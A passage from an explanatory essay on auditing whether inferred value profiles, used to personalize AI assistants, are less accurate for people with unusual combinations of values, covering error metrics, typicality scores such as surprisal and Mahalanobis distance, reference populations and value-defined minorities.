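# Measuring whether inferred value profiles are less accurate for people with unusual combinations of values

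## How a value profile is inferred from a few answers, and how its errors can fall unevenly

A value profile describes what one person values. It may consist of answers to a long list of questions, scores on a set of scales, or a summary in plain text. Few people will fill in a long questionnaire to personalize a chatbot, so developers infer most of the profile. A person answers a few questions, a statistical model or a language model fills in the rest, and the result may then steer an AI assistant's answers to that person. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, defines the core task as using a person's answers to one set of survey questions to predict their answers to questions the model has not seen.

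Researchers store the profile as scores or as text. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses 19 scores per person, one for each value in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. The scores come from a 57-item questionnaire that 959 Americans filled in. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), a language model condenses someone's earlier answers into at most 1,500 words, and a separate model call uses that text to predict their later answers.

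Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built the whole chain from question to steered assistant. They worked with American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of social attitudes, and rewrote its questions as choices between statements such as "religion is important in my life" and its negation. The system then runs in three steps:

- An encoder network turns the person's answers into 32 numbers, together with an estimate of how uncertain each number is. This is the profile, and none of the 32 numbers has a name.
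- A second network converts the numbers into a vector. The system adds that vector to the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which shifts the model's choices toward the person's own.
- The uncertainty estimate also picks the next question: the one whose answer should carry the most information about the answers still to be predicted. Questioning stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of where it started.

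On average, the system stopped after 8.1 of the 131 available questions and inferred the remaining answers. By then it had achieved 93.5% of the accuracy gain that a person's complete answers would have given.

### Error for one person

To test such a system, a tester has to split each person's real answers into shown answers, which the system receives, and scored answers, which the tester withholds and later compares with the system's guesses. Xu and colleagues withheld 40% of each respondent's answers and let the system choose its questions from the rest. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) also keeps scored answers out of the survey transcript behind each written profile, and it finalizes the profile before prediction starts.

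The imputation error is the difference between a filled-in answer and the answer the person gives. A person's error is the average of these differences over their scored answers, and the right way to measure each difference depends on the type of question.

For yes/no questions it is the share of wrong guesses. If person $i$ has $n_i$ scored answers $y_{ij}$ and the system guesses $\hat{y}_{ij}$, then

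$$e_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{ij} \neq y_{ij}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Two misses in eight answers give an error of 0.25.

For ordinal questions, such as a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), the error measure needs to reflect how far the guess is from the answer. The usual choice is the absolute difference $|\hat{y}_{ij} - y_{ij}|$, divided by the scale's range (here, 6 − 1 = 5) when averaging across scales of different lengths. If someone answered 5, a guess of 4 has an error of 1/5 and a guess of 2 has an error of 3/5. Measuring only the share of wrong guesses would treat the two as equally bad.

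For multiple-choice questions with unordered options, such as which of four national goals matters most, the error is again the share of wrong predictions. Random guessing is wrong half the time on a yes/no question and three quarters of the time on a question with four options. A person whose scored answers include more four-option questions will therefore look harder to predict for that reason alone, so error rates need to be reported separately for each question type or compared with the error rate from guessing.

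All of these measures are noisy for a single person. In the question-selection test, Xu and colleagues scored eight answers per respondent, so one lucky guess raises someone's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. An audit therefore compares groups of people.

Inferring a value profile resembles what survey statisticians call imputation, which means filling in answers that respondents skipped. Imputation aims to produce accurate estimates about the population, with margins of error that reflect the uncertainty, and whether any one respondent's answer is correct matters much less. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) filled in more than 5 million answers across four surveys and found language models at best competitive with established statistical methods. They also ranked 84 ways of prompting one model, first by accuracy on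 individual answers and then by how well the completed data reproduced a known statistical relationship. The two rankings correlated at 0.32 at most. One reason they give is that accuracy rewards a method for always predicting the likeliest answer. This matters a great deal for people with unusual combinations of values, because such a method will rarely predict an unlikely answer.

### Why a few answers can predict many

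A few answers can be used to infer a person's other views because views correlate. For example, someone who wants higher taxes on the wealthy is more likely than average to want strong unions. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) was an early and very clean test of how well a language model can use these correlations. The models it tested are long outdated, but its design still illustrates the mechanism better than most later work.

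The researchers started from a 2018 survey in which 564 people in the United States rated 64 contested statements, from "certainly false" to "certainly true", on topics such as ghosts, gun control and the moon landing. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together across people, sorted the statements into nine clusters. One cluster held supernatural beliefs, and another held the standard partisan disputes. For each respondent, the researchers set up a language model to play that person. They gave it the person's demographic details and, in some conditions, their real answer to one statement, then asked it about the other statements.

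With ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), the mean absolute error on a scale from −3 to +3 was as follows:

| What the model received | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 1.68 |
| Demographics only | 1.70 |
| Demographics and one belief from a different cluster | 1.67 |
| Demographics and one belief from the same cluster | 1.34 |

Demographics alone did not reduce the error here. Giving the model one related belief cut the error by about a fifth, while one unrelated belief barely changed it. The benefit also varied a lot by topic. The error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on supernatural beliefs, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan topics. For Llama 3.1, an unrelated belief raised the error from 1.91 to 2.16, so an extra answer can sometimes do harm. When Chuang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same answer it was about to be asked for, the error dropped to 0.42, which gives some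 idea of how much a system's measured accuracy can be inflated if the answers it is scored on are among those it is shown.

The statements in this survey are mostly factual claims, not values, and the clusters come from the same respondents whose answers the models then had to predict. Neither point changes the main lesson, which is that a system can be wrong about some people *because* it learned a correlation correctly. People who believe in communication with the dead, for example, tend also to believe in out-of-body travel. A system that uses this correlation will be right about most of them but wrong about anyone who holds the first belief and rejects the second. The study reports averages over all respondents, so it doesn't show how much accuracy those people lost from the seeded belief while everyone else gained.

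### How accurate the inference is now

Values are easier to infer from answers to direct questions than from ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried to infer them from conversation. Twenty participants chatted for about a month with a chatbot that was told to behave like a curious friend and given no instructions about values. Each participant sent an average of 159 messages. A language model then used only the chats to answer the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire as each participant, and the researchers compared its answers with the participant's own.

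The model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time on a six-point scale. Random guessing would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time, so the chats clearly carried information, though less than one might assume from the 63.6% alone.

Agreement differed by value. The model came within one point on 79.4% of answers about achievement, but on 54.0% for tradition and societal security each. On freedom of thought it came within one point 74.6% of the time, yet its weighted kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.01 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This is probably because nearly all the participants rated freedom of thought highly. A model can do well on such an item by giving everyone the same high score, but it will then be wrong about anyone who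 doesn't care for freedom of thought.

In one miss, a participant rated having a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2, with the explanation that the subject had never come up. In another, a participant rated being wealthy 5 and the model gave it 2. The model's stated reasons included a cheap kebab he had mentioned having for lunch.

The sample is small and narrow, consisting of people in their twenties (mean age 23) whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. Yun and colleagues treat their figures as descriptive, and they suspect that the group had too few people with traditional or security-minded values, which the model inferred poorly. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. In a blind comparison, a quarter of the participants preferred the inferred profile to their own survey profile, and some found that they had misread questions. The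 most important limitation here is that the study reports agreement for each value rather than for each person, so its table could look the same whether the model was equally wrong about twenty people or badly wrong about four.

*VISTA* comes closer to showing uneven error. Its steered model correctly predicted 64.9% of 73,288 withheld answers. Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy on the 27% of answers that differed from the most common response to the question. Accuracy on those was 40.7%, which implies about 74% on the rest.

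Part of that difference follows from how majority and minority answers are defined. A system that ignored the person and always guessed the most common response would get every majority answer right and every minority answer wrong. It would also score 73% overall, above the steered model's 64.9%. The steered model scored 6.4 points higher on minority answers with a personalised profile than with the population's average profile, and showed no clear change on the rest. The overall figure barely reflects this benefit.

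Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might well raise all these numbers. The larger limitation is that the breakdown groups results by answer rather than by person, and nearly everyone gives some minority answers. Xu and colleagues note that the fit between a user's answers and the learned structure identifies users with unusual profiles, but they leave using this signal to future work.

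### What an average conceals

Suppose a system's predictions are 80% accurate for 90% of people and 50% accurate for the other 10%. Its mean accuracy is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. An update then raises accuracy to 84% for the large group and lowers it to 40% for the small group. Mean accuracy rises to 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 40 = 79.6%.

The update raises mean accuracy by 2.6 points, but it also widens the gap between the groups from 30 points to 44. If these are yes/no questions, random guessing would now be more accurate for the small group. The mean can rise despite this because the large group has nine times as many people, so each point it gains offsets a nine-point loss in the small group. The large group gained four points, so the mean would still have risen if the small group's accuracy had fallen by almost 36 points, to just above 14%.

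This can happen without bad intent or even a bad method, because training that minimises average error makes this trade-off whenever it lowers the average. Developers can notice it only if they know who belongs to the 10%, which is hard to determine because people's values can be unusual in more than one way.

A woman might think nobody should be allowed to inherit anything, but hold ordinary opinions on everything else. A system will probably miss this rare view unless it asks about inheritance, though it may get everything else about her right. The measured error in her profile would then look small, even though inheritance could be the subject she cares about most.

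A man might go to church every week and want much stricter gun laws, lower taxes and more immigration. Millions of Americans share any one of these traits, but far fewer share all four, which makes the combination cross-cutting. If the system asks him about church and taxes, the usual correlations would lead it to predict that he opposes stricter gun laws and more immigration, and it can be wrong about both with high confidence. A count of minority answers like the one in *VISTA* might not flag him.

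Someone who picks a middling option on every question is easy to predict on an ordinal scale, since a guess near the average is never far off. But Xu and colleagues split multi-point scales at the midpoint to get two-sided questions, which turns a slight lean into a full yes or no and makes the same person almost unpredictable. This person is also hard to classify as typical or unusual, because they sit near the average on every scale, but people with no strong view on anything may be quite rare.

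An audit that wants to find out whether people like these get worse profiles has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

- It needs a score for how unusual a person's whole set of answers is, and a reference population to compute it against.
- It has to say which minorities it cares about, in terms of what they hold and not only their age, race or party.
- The test must not manufacture the gap, which can happen when the same answers serve both to label someone unusual and to measure the error.
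- It has to choose how to compare error between typical and atypical people, and how large a difference counts.
- Where the system is wrong about someone, the audit should check whether the wrong answers lean toward the stereotype of people who resemble them.
- It should check whether 80% confidence means 80% correct for atypical people as well as for everyone else.
- If there is a gap, it has to work out whether the cause is unstable answers from the people themselves, too few shown answers, or a fault in the model.
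- Finally, it has to decide how much its data can support about people who are, by definition, few.

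## Scoring how unusual a person's combination of values is

A typicality score turns a person's answers into one number, so that an auditor can sort people from most to least typical and see whether the system's error rises as typicality falls. The auditor computes the score from sorting answers, which the system never receives and which don't count toward its measured error. Several scores are possible, and they often rank the same person differently, mainly because some account only for rare answers while others also account for common answers that rarely occur together.

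### Surprisal

The most direct score is based on how many people give the same answers. If $P(x)$ is the share of the reference population whose answers are exactly $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$, the surprisal of those answers, in bits, is

$$s(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

Surprisal rises by one bit each time the share of people who give the same answers halves. Answers that a quarter of people give have a surprisal of 2 bits, and answers that one person in 1,024 gives have a surprisal of 10 bits.

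The total can be split into a part that comes from the single answers and a part that comes from their combination:

$$-\log_2 P(x) = \sum_j -\log_2 P(x_j) \;+\; \log_2 \frac{\prod_j P(x_j)}{P(x)}$$

The sum is the surprisal the person would have if answers to different questions were independent. The last term corrects for dependence between the answers. It is positive when people give this combination of answers less often than independence would predict, and negative when they give it more often.

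Suppose half the population holds view A and half holds view B, with 40% holding both, 40% holding neither, 10% holding only A and 10% holding only B. On a separate question, 10% hold view C.

| Person | Surprisal (bits) | From single answers | From the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds both A and B, or neither | 1.32 | 2.00 | −0.68 |
| Holds A without B, or B without A | 3.32 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
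| Holds C (that question alone) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

The cross-cutting person and the holder of view C have the same total surprisal, but a system is likely to get them wrong for different reasons. It misreads the cross-cutting person because it relies on correlations between values, but it would miss view C even if it ignored those correlations. An audit should therefore report the surprisal from rare individual values separately from the surprisal from rare combinations.

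For two questions, the combination term is the negative of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer makes the other less surprising. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) shows that with two yes/no views, the term always has one sign for the two matching patterns and the opposite sign for the two cross-cutting patterns, so the sign alone is enough to identify a cross-cutting person. For more than two questions, the same quantity is called "specific correlation" in *Multivariate Pointwise Information-Driven Data Sampling and Visualization* (2019) and "point-wise total correlation" in *TCGM* (2020).

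Its average over the population is called total correlation. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) gives this as the sum of the questions' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. In the example it is 0.28 bits. An auditor should calculate it first, because if it is close to zero, the questions are almost unrelated and hardly anyone can be cross-cutting on them.

The weakness of surprisal is that it needs $P(x)$ for every pattern of answers, including patterns that nobody in the data has given. The other scores avoid this problem but have other weaknesses.

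### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's answers are from the population average, allowing for the way answers vary together:

$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of average answers and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the answers, so the score can be computed from only averages and pairwise correlations. If answers followed a multivariate normal distribution, ranking people by $D^2$ would be the same as ranking them by surprisal.

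In the example, views A and B correlate at 0.6. The squared distance is 1.25 for people who hold both views or neither, and 5 for people who hold only one. Straight-line distance would be the same for everyone, so the difference comes from the covariance matrix.

Distance from the average profile fails badly when the population consists of two opposed camps with few people in between. A person who picks a middling option on every question then gets a distance near zero, the most typical score possible, even though few people share those values.

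In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) used a definition that could avoid this problem. To score inputs to image and text classifiers, they fitted a normal distribution to each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes. An input is atypical only if it fits none of the classes well. An auditor could similarly divide respondents into groups with similar values and score each person against the group that fits best, but would have to choose the number of groups. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that these densities are hard to estimate when there are many dimensions.

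Nearly identical questions cause another failure. Suppose two questions correlate at 0.95, and someone scores one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other. Their squared distance is 40, compared with about 1 for someone who scores one standard deviation above average on both. A person who misread one question could therefore look like the most unusual person in the survey.

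### Scores from recommender research

Researchers who build recommender systems for films and music have long studied a similar problem, which is whether people with niche tastes get worse recommendations. They call closeness to the majority's taste "mainstreamness". Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, describe non-mainstream users as people who like rarely chosen items, or who reject items that most people accept or accept items that most people reject. Both criteria apply to single items, as do most of the field's scores.

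Nearest-neighbour distance is an exception. It is the average distance to the $k$ most similar people:

$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} d(x, x_i)$$

where $d$ could be the share of questions on which two people answer differently and $N_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ closest people. It needs raw answers but no model of the population. A related score, the local outlier factor, compares how tightly packed the people around someone are with how tightly packed those neighbours' own surroundings are. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value well above 1 means the person is isolated.

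Both scores can detect an unusual combination, because someone who holds one will have few close neighbours. They are not very sensitive to a single rare view, since one mismatch in fifty questions adds only 0.02 to the distance. Members of a small, like-minded minority can also score as typical, because they have each other as neighbours. With very many questions, most people are roughly the same distance from everyone else.

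Zhu and Caverlee (2022), in *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning*, compared the local outlier factor with three other scores on artificial data in which they knew who was niche. They simulated 1,600 users who liked mainstream items and two groups of 200 who each liked a different set of unpopular items. Each score then flagged the 400 users it rated least mainstream, with the following accuracy:

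| Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre in a space that a neural network learns (DeepSVDD) | 0.73 |
| Cosine similarity to the average user | 0.68 |
| Average similarity to all other users | 0.66 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.31 |

These figures are presumably the share of flagged users who were niche, because accuracy over all 2,000 users could not fall below 0.60 even if every flag were wrong. If so, flagging at random would score 0.20, and the local outlier factor did only slightly better than chance. Zhu and Caverlee suggest that it works poorly on sparse, high-dimensional data. The test design may also have lowered its score, because each niche user had 199 others with the same taste close by.

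This ranking shouldn't decide which score an audit of values uses. The niche users in the test all liked unpopular things, and nobody in it had a cross-cutting taste. Average similarity did fairly well there, but it can be blind to cross-cutting combinations. If similarity is the share of questions on which two people agree, then a person's average similarity to the whole population is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[x_{j} = x_{vj}] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j P(x_j)$$

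which is just the average popularity of that person's answers. In the example, everyone scores 0.5 on views A and B, cross-cutting or not. The churchgoer who wants stricter gun laws, lower taxes and more immigration would look ordinary if each of those views were common.

Zhu and Caverlee measured similarity differently, with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both users like by the number that at least one of them likes. Ignoring items that neither user likes makes sense for films, because most people haven't seen most of the catalogue, but "no" is a real answer to a survey question. In the example, people who reject both A and B would have zero similarity to everyone who holds either view, even though 40% of the population rejects both. An auditor who uses this score first has to give each answer option its own column, so that a shared "no" counts as a match.

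Popularity scores compare a person's choices with the population's. Bauer and Schedl (2019), in *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, did this with about 800 million plays from 53,259 users of the music service Last.fm. Some of their measures compare each artist's share of the user's plays with that artist's share of the population's plays. Others rank the artists for the user and for the population, then calculate Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The ranking version also works well for value profiles. It can compare how a person ranks achievement, tradition and the other Schwartz values with how the population ranks them, and the result isn't affected by whether the person tends to give high or low ratings in general.

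A common score for rating scales is "abnormality", the average absolute difference between a person's ratings and each item's average rating. Gras, Brun and Boyer (2015), in *Identifying Users with Atypical Preferences to Anticipate Inaccurate Recommendations*, point out two faults. Strict raters look abnormal even if they like the same films as everyone else, and so does anyone who rates controversial films. The second fault would be serious in a survey of values. If half the population answers 1 and nearly everyone else answers 6, the average is about 3.5, and almost everyone is 2.5 points away from it. The rare person who answers 3 or 4 looks the most typical. Gras and colleagues reduce these problems by measuring each rating relative to the person's own average and by giving controversial items less weight. The lower weight is a drawback in an audit of values, since the controversial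 questions may be the ones people care about most.

### The same person can be mainstream and niche

In *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Li (2023) applied Zhu and Caverlee's four scores to real film ratings from the MovieLens 1M dataset. The scores were only somewhat correlated. Average similarity and similarity to the average user placed most people in the middle and few at the extremes. The local outlier factor and DeepSVDD scores were heavily skewed, in opposite directions. Li concludes that the same user can count as mainstream or non-mainstream depending on the definition.

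The gap between groups can still look similar whichever score is used. On the same dataset, Zhu and Caverlee divided users into fifths by each of the four scores and measured recommendation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the four scores, quality was between 0.21 and 0.22 for the least mainstream fifth and between 0.46 and 0.48 for the most mainstream fifth.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because cosine similarity to the average user partly measures how active someone is. Among users whose films are equally popular on average, it rises with the square root of the number of films they like. A recommender also has more data to learn from when users are active, so some of the agreement might come from differences in activity, which a survey that asks everyone the same questions wouldn't reproduce. Even if the gap is real, agreement on its size doesn't show that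 the scores agree on which people are most unusual, and that matters when an auditor wants to know why particular people got bad profiles.

### Choosing the reference population

How unusual a person is depends on whom they are compared with. Bauer and Schedl used three measures of how mainstream a user's taste in music is, and calculated each one against all users and against users in the same country. China was among the five least mainstream countries on all three global measures, but scored high on all three national ones. Chinese users' rankings of artists had an average correlation of 0.13 with the global ranking and 0.34 with the Chinese ranking. Across all users, the average correlation was 0.17 with the global ranking and 0.22 with the ranking for the user's own country.

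Pooling samples from different countries can misstate how unusual a view is in each one. A view that 40% of people hold in one country and 4% hold in another has a surprisal of 1.3 bits in the first and 4.6 bits in the second. Pooling equally large samples from the two countries gives it a surprisal of 2.2 bits for everyone, which is too high for the first country and too low for the second.

The right reference population depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a system treats unusual citizens worse, an audit should compare each person with the country's adults, which requires a representative survey. To test whether the system does badly where it had few examples to learn from, the audit should compare each person with the people in the training data. Some audits of reward models do this with a support rate, which measures how far other users in the data share a user's preferences.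 A person can be common in the country but rare in the data, such as an elderly religious believer among a chatbot's users. For most audits, the national population is the better main reference, with the training data as a second one to help explain any gap in accuracy.

In a small reference population, each person noticeably affects the standard they are judged by. Estonia, with only 107 users, came first on two of Bauer and Schedl's three national measures. Estonian listeners may really be unusually alike, but heavy listeners in such a small group also pull the national profile toward their own listening. An auditor should therefore exclude each person from the reference data used to score them.

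### Questions, weights and limited data

Surprisal grows with the number of questions. If twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions each split respondents evenly, everyone who answers them all has a surprisal of 20 bits, and no one is more unusual than anyone else. Comparisons between questionnaires should therefore use percentiles. People who skipped questions need separate treatment, because answering fewer questions lowers their surprisal.

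Redundant questions distort the scores more. If five questions all amount to asking whether God exists, and the same 10% of people answer "no" to all five, an atheist's total surprisal is still 3.32 bits, because the other four answers add nothing. But splitting that total gives a badly misleading result. The single answers contribute 16.6 bits and their combination contributes −13.3, which could hide a cross-cutting combination elsewhere in the same profile. Scores based on popularity or average similarity also count the atheism five times. The remedy is to merge questions that measure the same thing into one scale, then look for unusual combinations across scales.

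Survey weights matter because no sample matches the population exactly. If a survey reached too few people of some kind, each of those it did reach should count for more:

$$\hat{P}(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[x_i = x]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. If 20 of 1,000 respondents hold a view, its unweighted surprisal is 5.6 bits. If those 20 belong to an under-sampled group and carry 2.5 times the average weight, the estimate becomes 5% and the surprisal 4.3 bits. Without weights, an audit would confuse people whom the survey failed to reach with people whose values are rare.

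Weights also make estimates noisier. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. By this formula, 1,000 respondents are equivalent to 800 equally weighted ones if half of them count three times as much as the other half.

The hardest problem is estimating the joint distribution of values. Twenty yes/no questions have 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers, so almost every pattern will be missing from any survey. Merging questions helps, but can still leave too few respondents per pattern. The belief survey that Chuang and colleagues used had 564 respondents and nine clusters of statements. Scoring each cluster as simply high or low would give 512 possible patterns, an average of about one respondent per pattern. A pattern that one person in 1,000 holds has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 people.

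The auditor therefore needs a model that fills in the missing patterns. For twenty yes/no questions, a model with one parameter per question and one per pair of questions needs only 210 parameters. It can recognise a pair of views that seldom go together, but not a trio that is rare although each pair within it is common. A latent class model assumes that the population consists of several hidden groups and that answers are unrelated within each group:

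$$P(x) = \sum_c \pi_c \prod_j P(x_j \mid c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the size of group $c$. This deals better with opposed camps.

An auditor should choose the model that gives the highest probability to the answers of respondents it wasn't fitted to. A model that is too simple pulls the combination term toward zero, which makes people with cross-cutting values look ordinary. If the model is too flexible, it fits chance patterns in the sample that don't hold in the population. To check how much the scores depend on the sample, the auditor can refit the model on random resamples of the respondents and count how often each person stays in the least typical tenth. If many people move in and out of that tenth, the data can support broad bands of typicality but not a precise ranking.

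### Why a language model's likelihood won't do

The probability a language model assigns to a description of someone's values doesn't measure how many people hold those values. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of a prompt as a measure of atypicality, but their aim is to tell whether the model's training data represents the prompt well.

One difficulty is that the probability of a description depends partly on its wording. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of "The coin landed on Heads" and "Heads", which report the same event but are strings with different probabilities. A long description of a common outlook can easily be less probable than a short description of a rare one.

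People don't write about things in proportion to how often they occur. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates this "reporting bias" with breathing, which people do constantly but rarely mention. The same bias probably affects writing about values. Committed partisans write a great deal about politics, while people with mixed or moderate views may write very little, so a model trained on text could easily overestimate how common partisan combinations of values are.

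Having the model answer the survey many times, in the role of different people, avoids the wording problem, but its answers can vary much less than people's do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 30 people with language models that played those same people. On a question about disliking change, 8 people answered 1, 13 answered 2, 8 answered 3 and one answered 4. One model answered 2 in 552 of its 560 attempts. Its average was close to the human average, but any answer other than 2 would have a surprisal of at least 6.1 bits under this model. Among the people, answer 1 had a surprisal of 1.9 bits. An auditor who relied on the model would label 17 of the 30 people as highly unusual.

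A single correction wouldn't fix this. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews earlier work that found that language models' answers to World Values Survey questions vary too little and that their bias changes from topic to topic. The order and labelling of the options also strongly affect the answers.

A language model could still serve as the joint model if it is trained on real respondents' answers and its probabilities are then checked against other respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* contains a suitable check. It scores a model's probabilities as forecasts of each person's own answers and compares them with a forecast based on how often other respondents gave each answer. A model that can't beat the frequency-based forecast should not be used to score how unusual people are.

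### Why bad predictions can't define atypical people

Li proposes skipping all these definitions and using recommendation accuracy to measure how mainstream a user is. A user who gets poor recommendations from a model counts as non-mainstream for that model. Li reasons that someone with unusual tastes may still get good recommendations from a capable model and so doesn't need help. This makes sense for Li's purpose of deciding which users should get more weight in training.

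The same definition is circular in an audit of whether unusual people get worse profiles, because it makes the answer yes before anyone has collected data. Li reports that the accuracy-based score correlates much better with accuracy on test data than average similarity does, as one would expect, since the score and the test accuracy both measure how well the same model serves the same user. Who counts as unusual also depends on the system, so an auditor couldn't compare two systems, or two versions of one system, on the same group of unusual people. Zhu and Caverlee similarly criticise earlier work for identifying niche users by the quality of the recommendations they receive and not by their preferences.

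Unusual people and badly predicted people are overlapping but different groups. Among 821 film raters, Gras and colleagues found correlations of 0.44 to 0.55 between their three abnormality scores and a person's prediction error. A quarter of the people flagged by the basic abnormality score had a lower error than the median user. Half of the users with the largest errors (above 2 on a five-point scale) were not flagged by any of the scores. Some of them may have been unusual in ways the scores can't detect, and others may have rated films inconsistently.

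A milder form of this circularity arises more easily. An auditor who tries several typicality scores and keeps the one most strongly linked to error will exaggerate the gap. Gras and colleagues preferred the score that best predicted error, but this was reasonable for their purpose, which was to anticipate bad recommendations. Xu and colleagues' idea of identifying unusual users by how badly their answers fit the structure the system has learned carries a similar risk, because the system under audit would then partly determine who counts as unusual. The auditor should choose the scores, the reference population and the cut-off before looking at any errors, and should fit the joint model separately from the system.

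### Report at least two scores

Since no single score identifies every kind of unusual person, an audit should report at least two, along with how well they agree. Surprisal under a joint model, with its two parts shown separately, works well alongside average distance to the nearest 20 or so people. The distance score needs no model of the population, so an error in the joint model won't affect it. Average popularity would add little to surprisal because it largely repeats the single-answer part.

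Agreement between the two scores should be reported as a rank correlation over everyone and as the number of people both scores place in the least typical tenth. With 1,000 people, each score's least typical tenth contains 100, and two unrelated scores would have about 10 people in common. The audit should then report the system's error separately for people in both tenths and people in only one. If the error is high only among people with a large combination term, the system is probably relying too heavily on correlations between views. If it is high only among people with rare single answers, the system may be guessing the common answer.

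## Defining minorities by what people hold instead of by demographics

Audits of language models often check for unequal treatment by comparing accuracy between demographic groups, such as age bands or income levels. This is a reasonable way to look for discrimination, but it can miss a gap in accuracy between people with common values and people with unusual ones.

### What a demographic breakdown measures

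*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this kind, the Value Inequity Index. The researchers turned 253 questions from the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death", and set aside 800 respondents, balanced across demographic groups, as test individuals. A language model saw up to 200 statements that a person had chosen, then predicted which statement that person had chosen for each of 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

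They then grouped the 800 people along 13 demographic dimensions, such as income level. If $A_g$ is the model's accuracy for group $g$ and $D_k$ is the set of groups on dimension $k$, the index is

$$\sigma_{\text{inequity}} = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{k=1}^{13} \mathrm{SD}\big(\{A_g : g \in D_k\}\big)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. For example, if accuracy is 60% for people with low incomes, 63% for middle incomes and 66% for high incomes, income contributes a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The index is the average of 13 such figures, and zero means that the model is equally accurate for every group on every dimension.

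Across ten models, all since replaced by newer ones, the index ranged from 1.94 for Llama-3.1-70B to 3.24 for Qwen2-72B. The index is useful because it can differ between models with the same overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o were both 63.7% accurate overall, but GPT-4o's index was 2.87, compared with Llama's 1.94.

Averaging across dimensions can hide large gaps, though. If a model is 10 points less accurate for one of two groups on one dimension and equally accurate for both on the other twelve, its index is 5/13, or about 0.4. Small groups, by contrast, inflate the index. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, the measured accuracy of a group of 50 people will typically be off by about 1.1 points by chance, so even a perfectly fair model would score above zero.

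Neither problem is as serious for this purpose as what happens to a minority that is defined by its values. Suppose a system has accuracy $a$ for people with common values and $a - \Delta$ for people with some unusual combination, and that a share $p_g$ of demographic group $g$ holds the combination. Then

$$A_g = a - p_g\,\Delta$$

and the difference in accuracy between two demographic groups is $\Delta$ multiplied by the difference in their shares. In the earlier example, a system was 80% accurate for most people and 50% accurate for a tenth of them. If that tenth is spread evenly over all demographic groups, the index is exactly zero. The index would stay at zero if the minority's accuracy fell to 40%, or to nothing at all.

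Real minorities are rarely spread so evenly across demographic groups, but moderate unevenness doesn't make the accuracy gap much easier to detect. If 8% of one group and 12% of another hold the combination, a 30-point gap between people with common and unusual values appears as a 1.2-point gap between the groups, which an auditor would probably dismiss as noise.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics reveal too little about a person to stand in for their values, but part of their evidence is less clear. GPT-4o was 54.8% accurate with no information about the person, 60.3% with only demographics and 60.6% with 50 value statements, so demographics improved its accuracy about as much as the statements did. The stronger evidence comes from a method that uses no language model. It finds the other respondents who share the most answers with a person and predicts whatever most of them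 chose, and it was 73.7% accurate. People's answers therefore contain a lot of information that GPT-4o did not use. Giving everyone the most common answer worldwide would have been 65.0% accurate, which is higher than any of the ten models.

An audit still needs a demographic breakdown, because a system that serves poor or elderly people badly is a problem whatever their values. It also needs groups of people who hold the same unusual values.

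### Naming pairs, setting a cut-off or asking people

The simplest way to define a minority by what people hold is to name a pair of views in advance, such as wanting a higher minimum wage and opposing public funding for abortion. The result is easy to understand, for example that the system is 20 points less accurate for people who hold both views. Good candidates are pairs that people in the reference population seldom hold together, because a system that relies on the usual correlations will make wrong inferences about those who do.

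The drawback is that when views are strongly correlated, few people have unusual combinations of values. In the earlier example, where views A and B correlate at 0.6, 10% of people hold A without B, or 100 people in a sample of 1,000. At a correlation of 0.8, only 5% would, or 50 people.

An auditor who names pairs of values also finds only the
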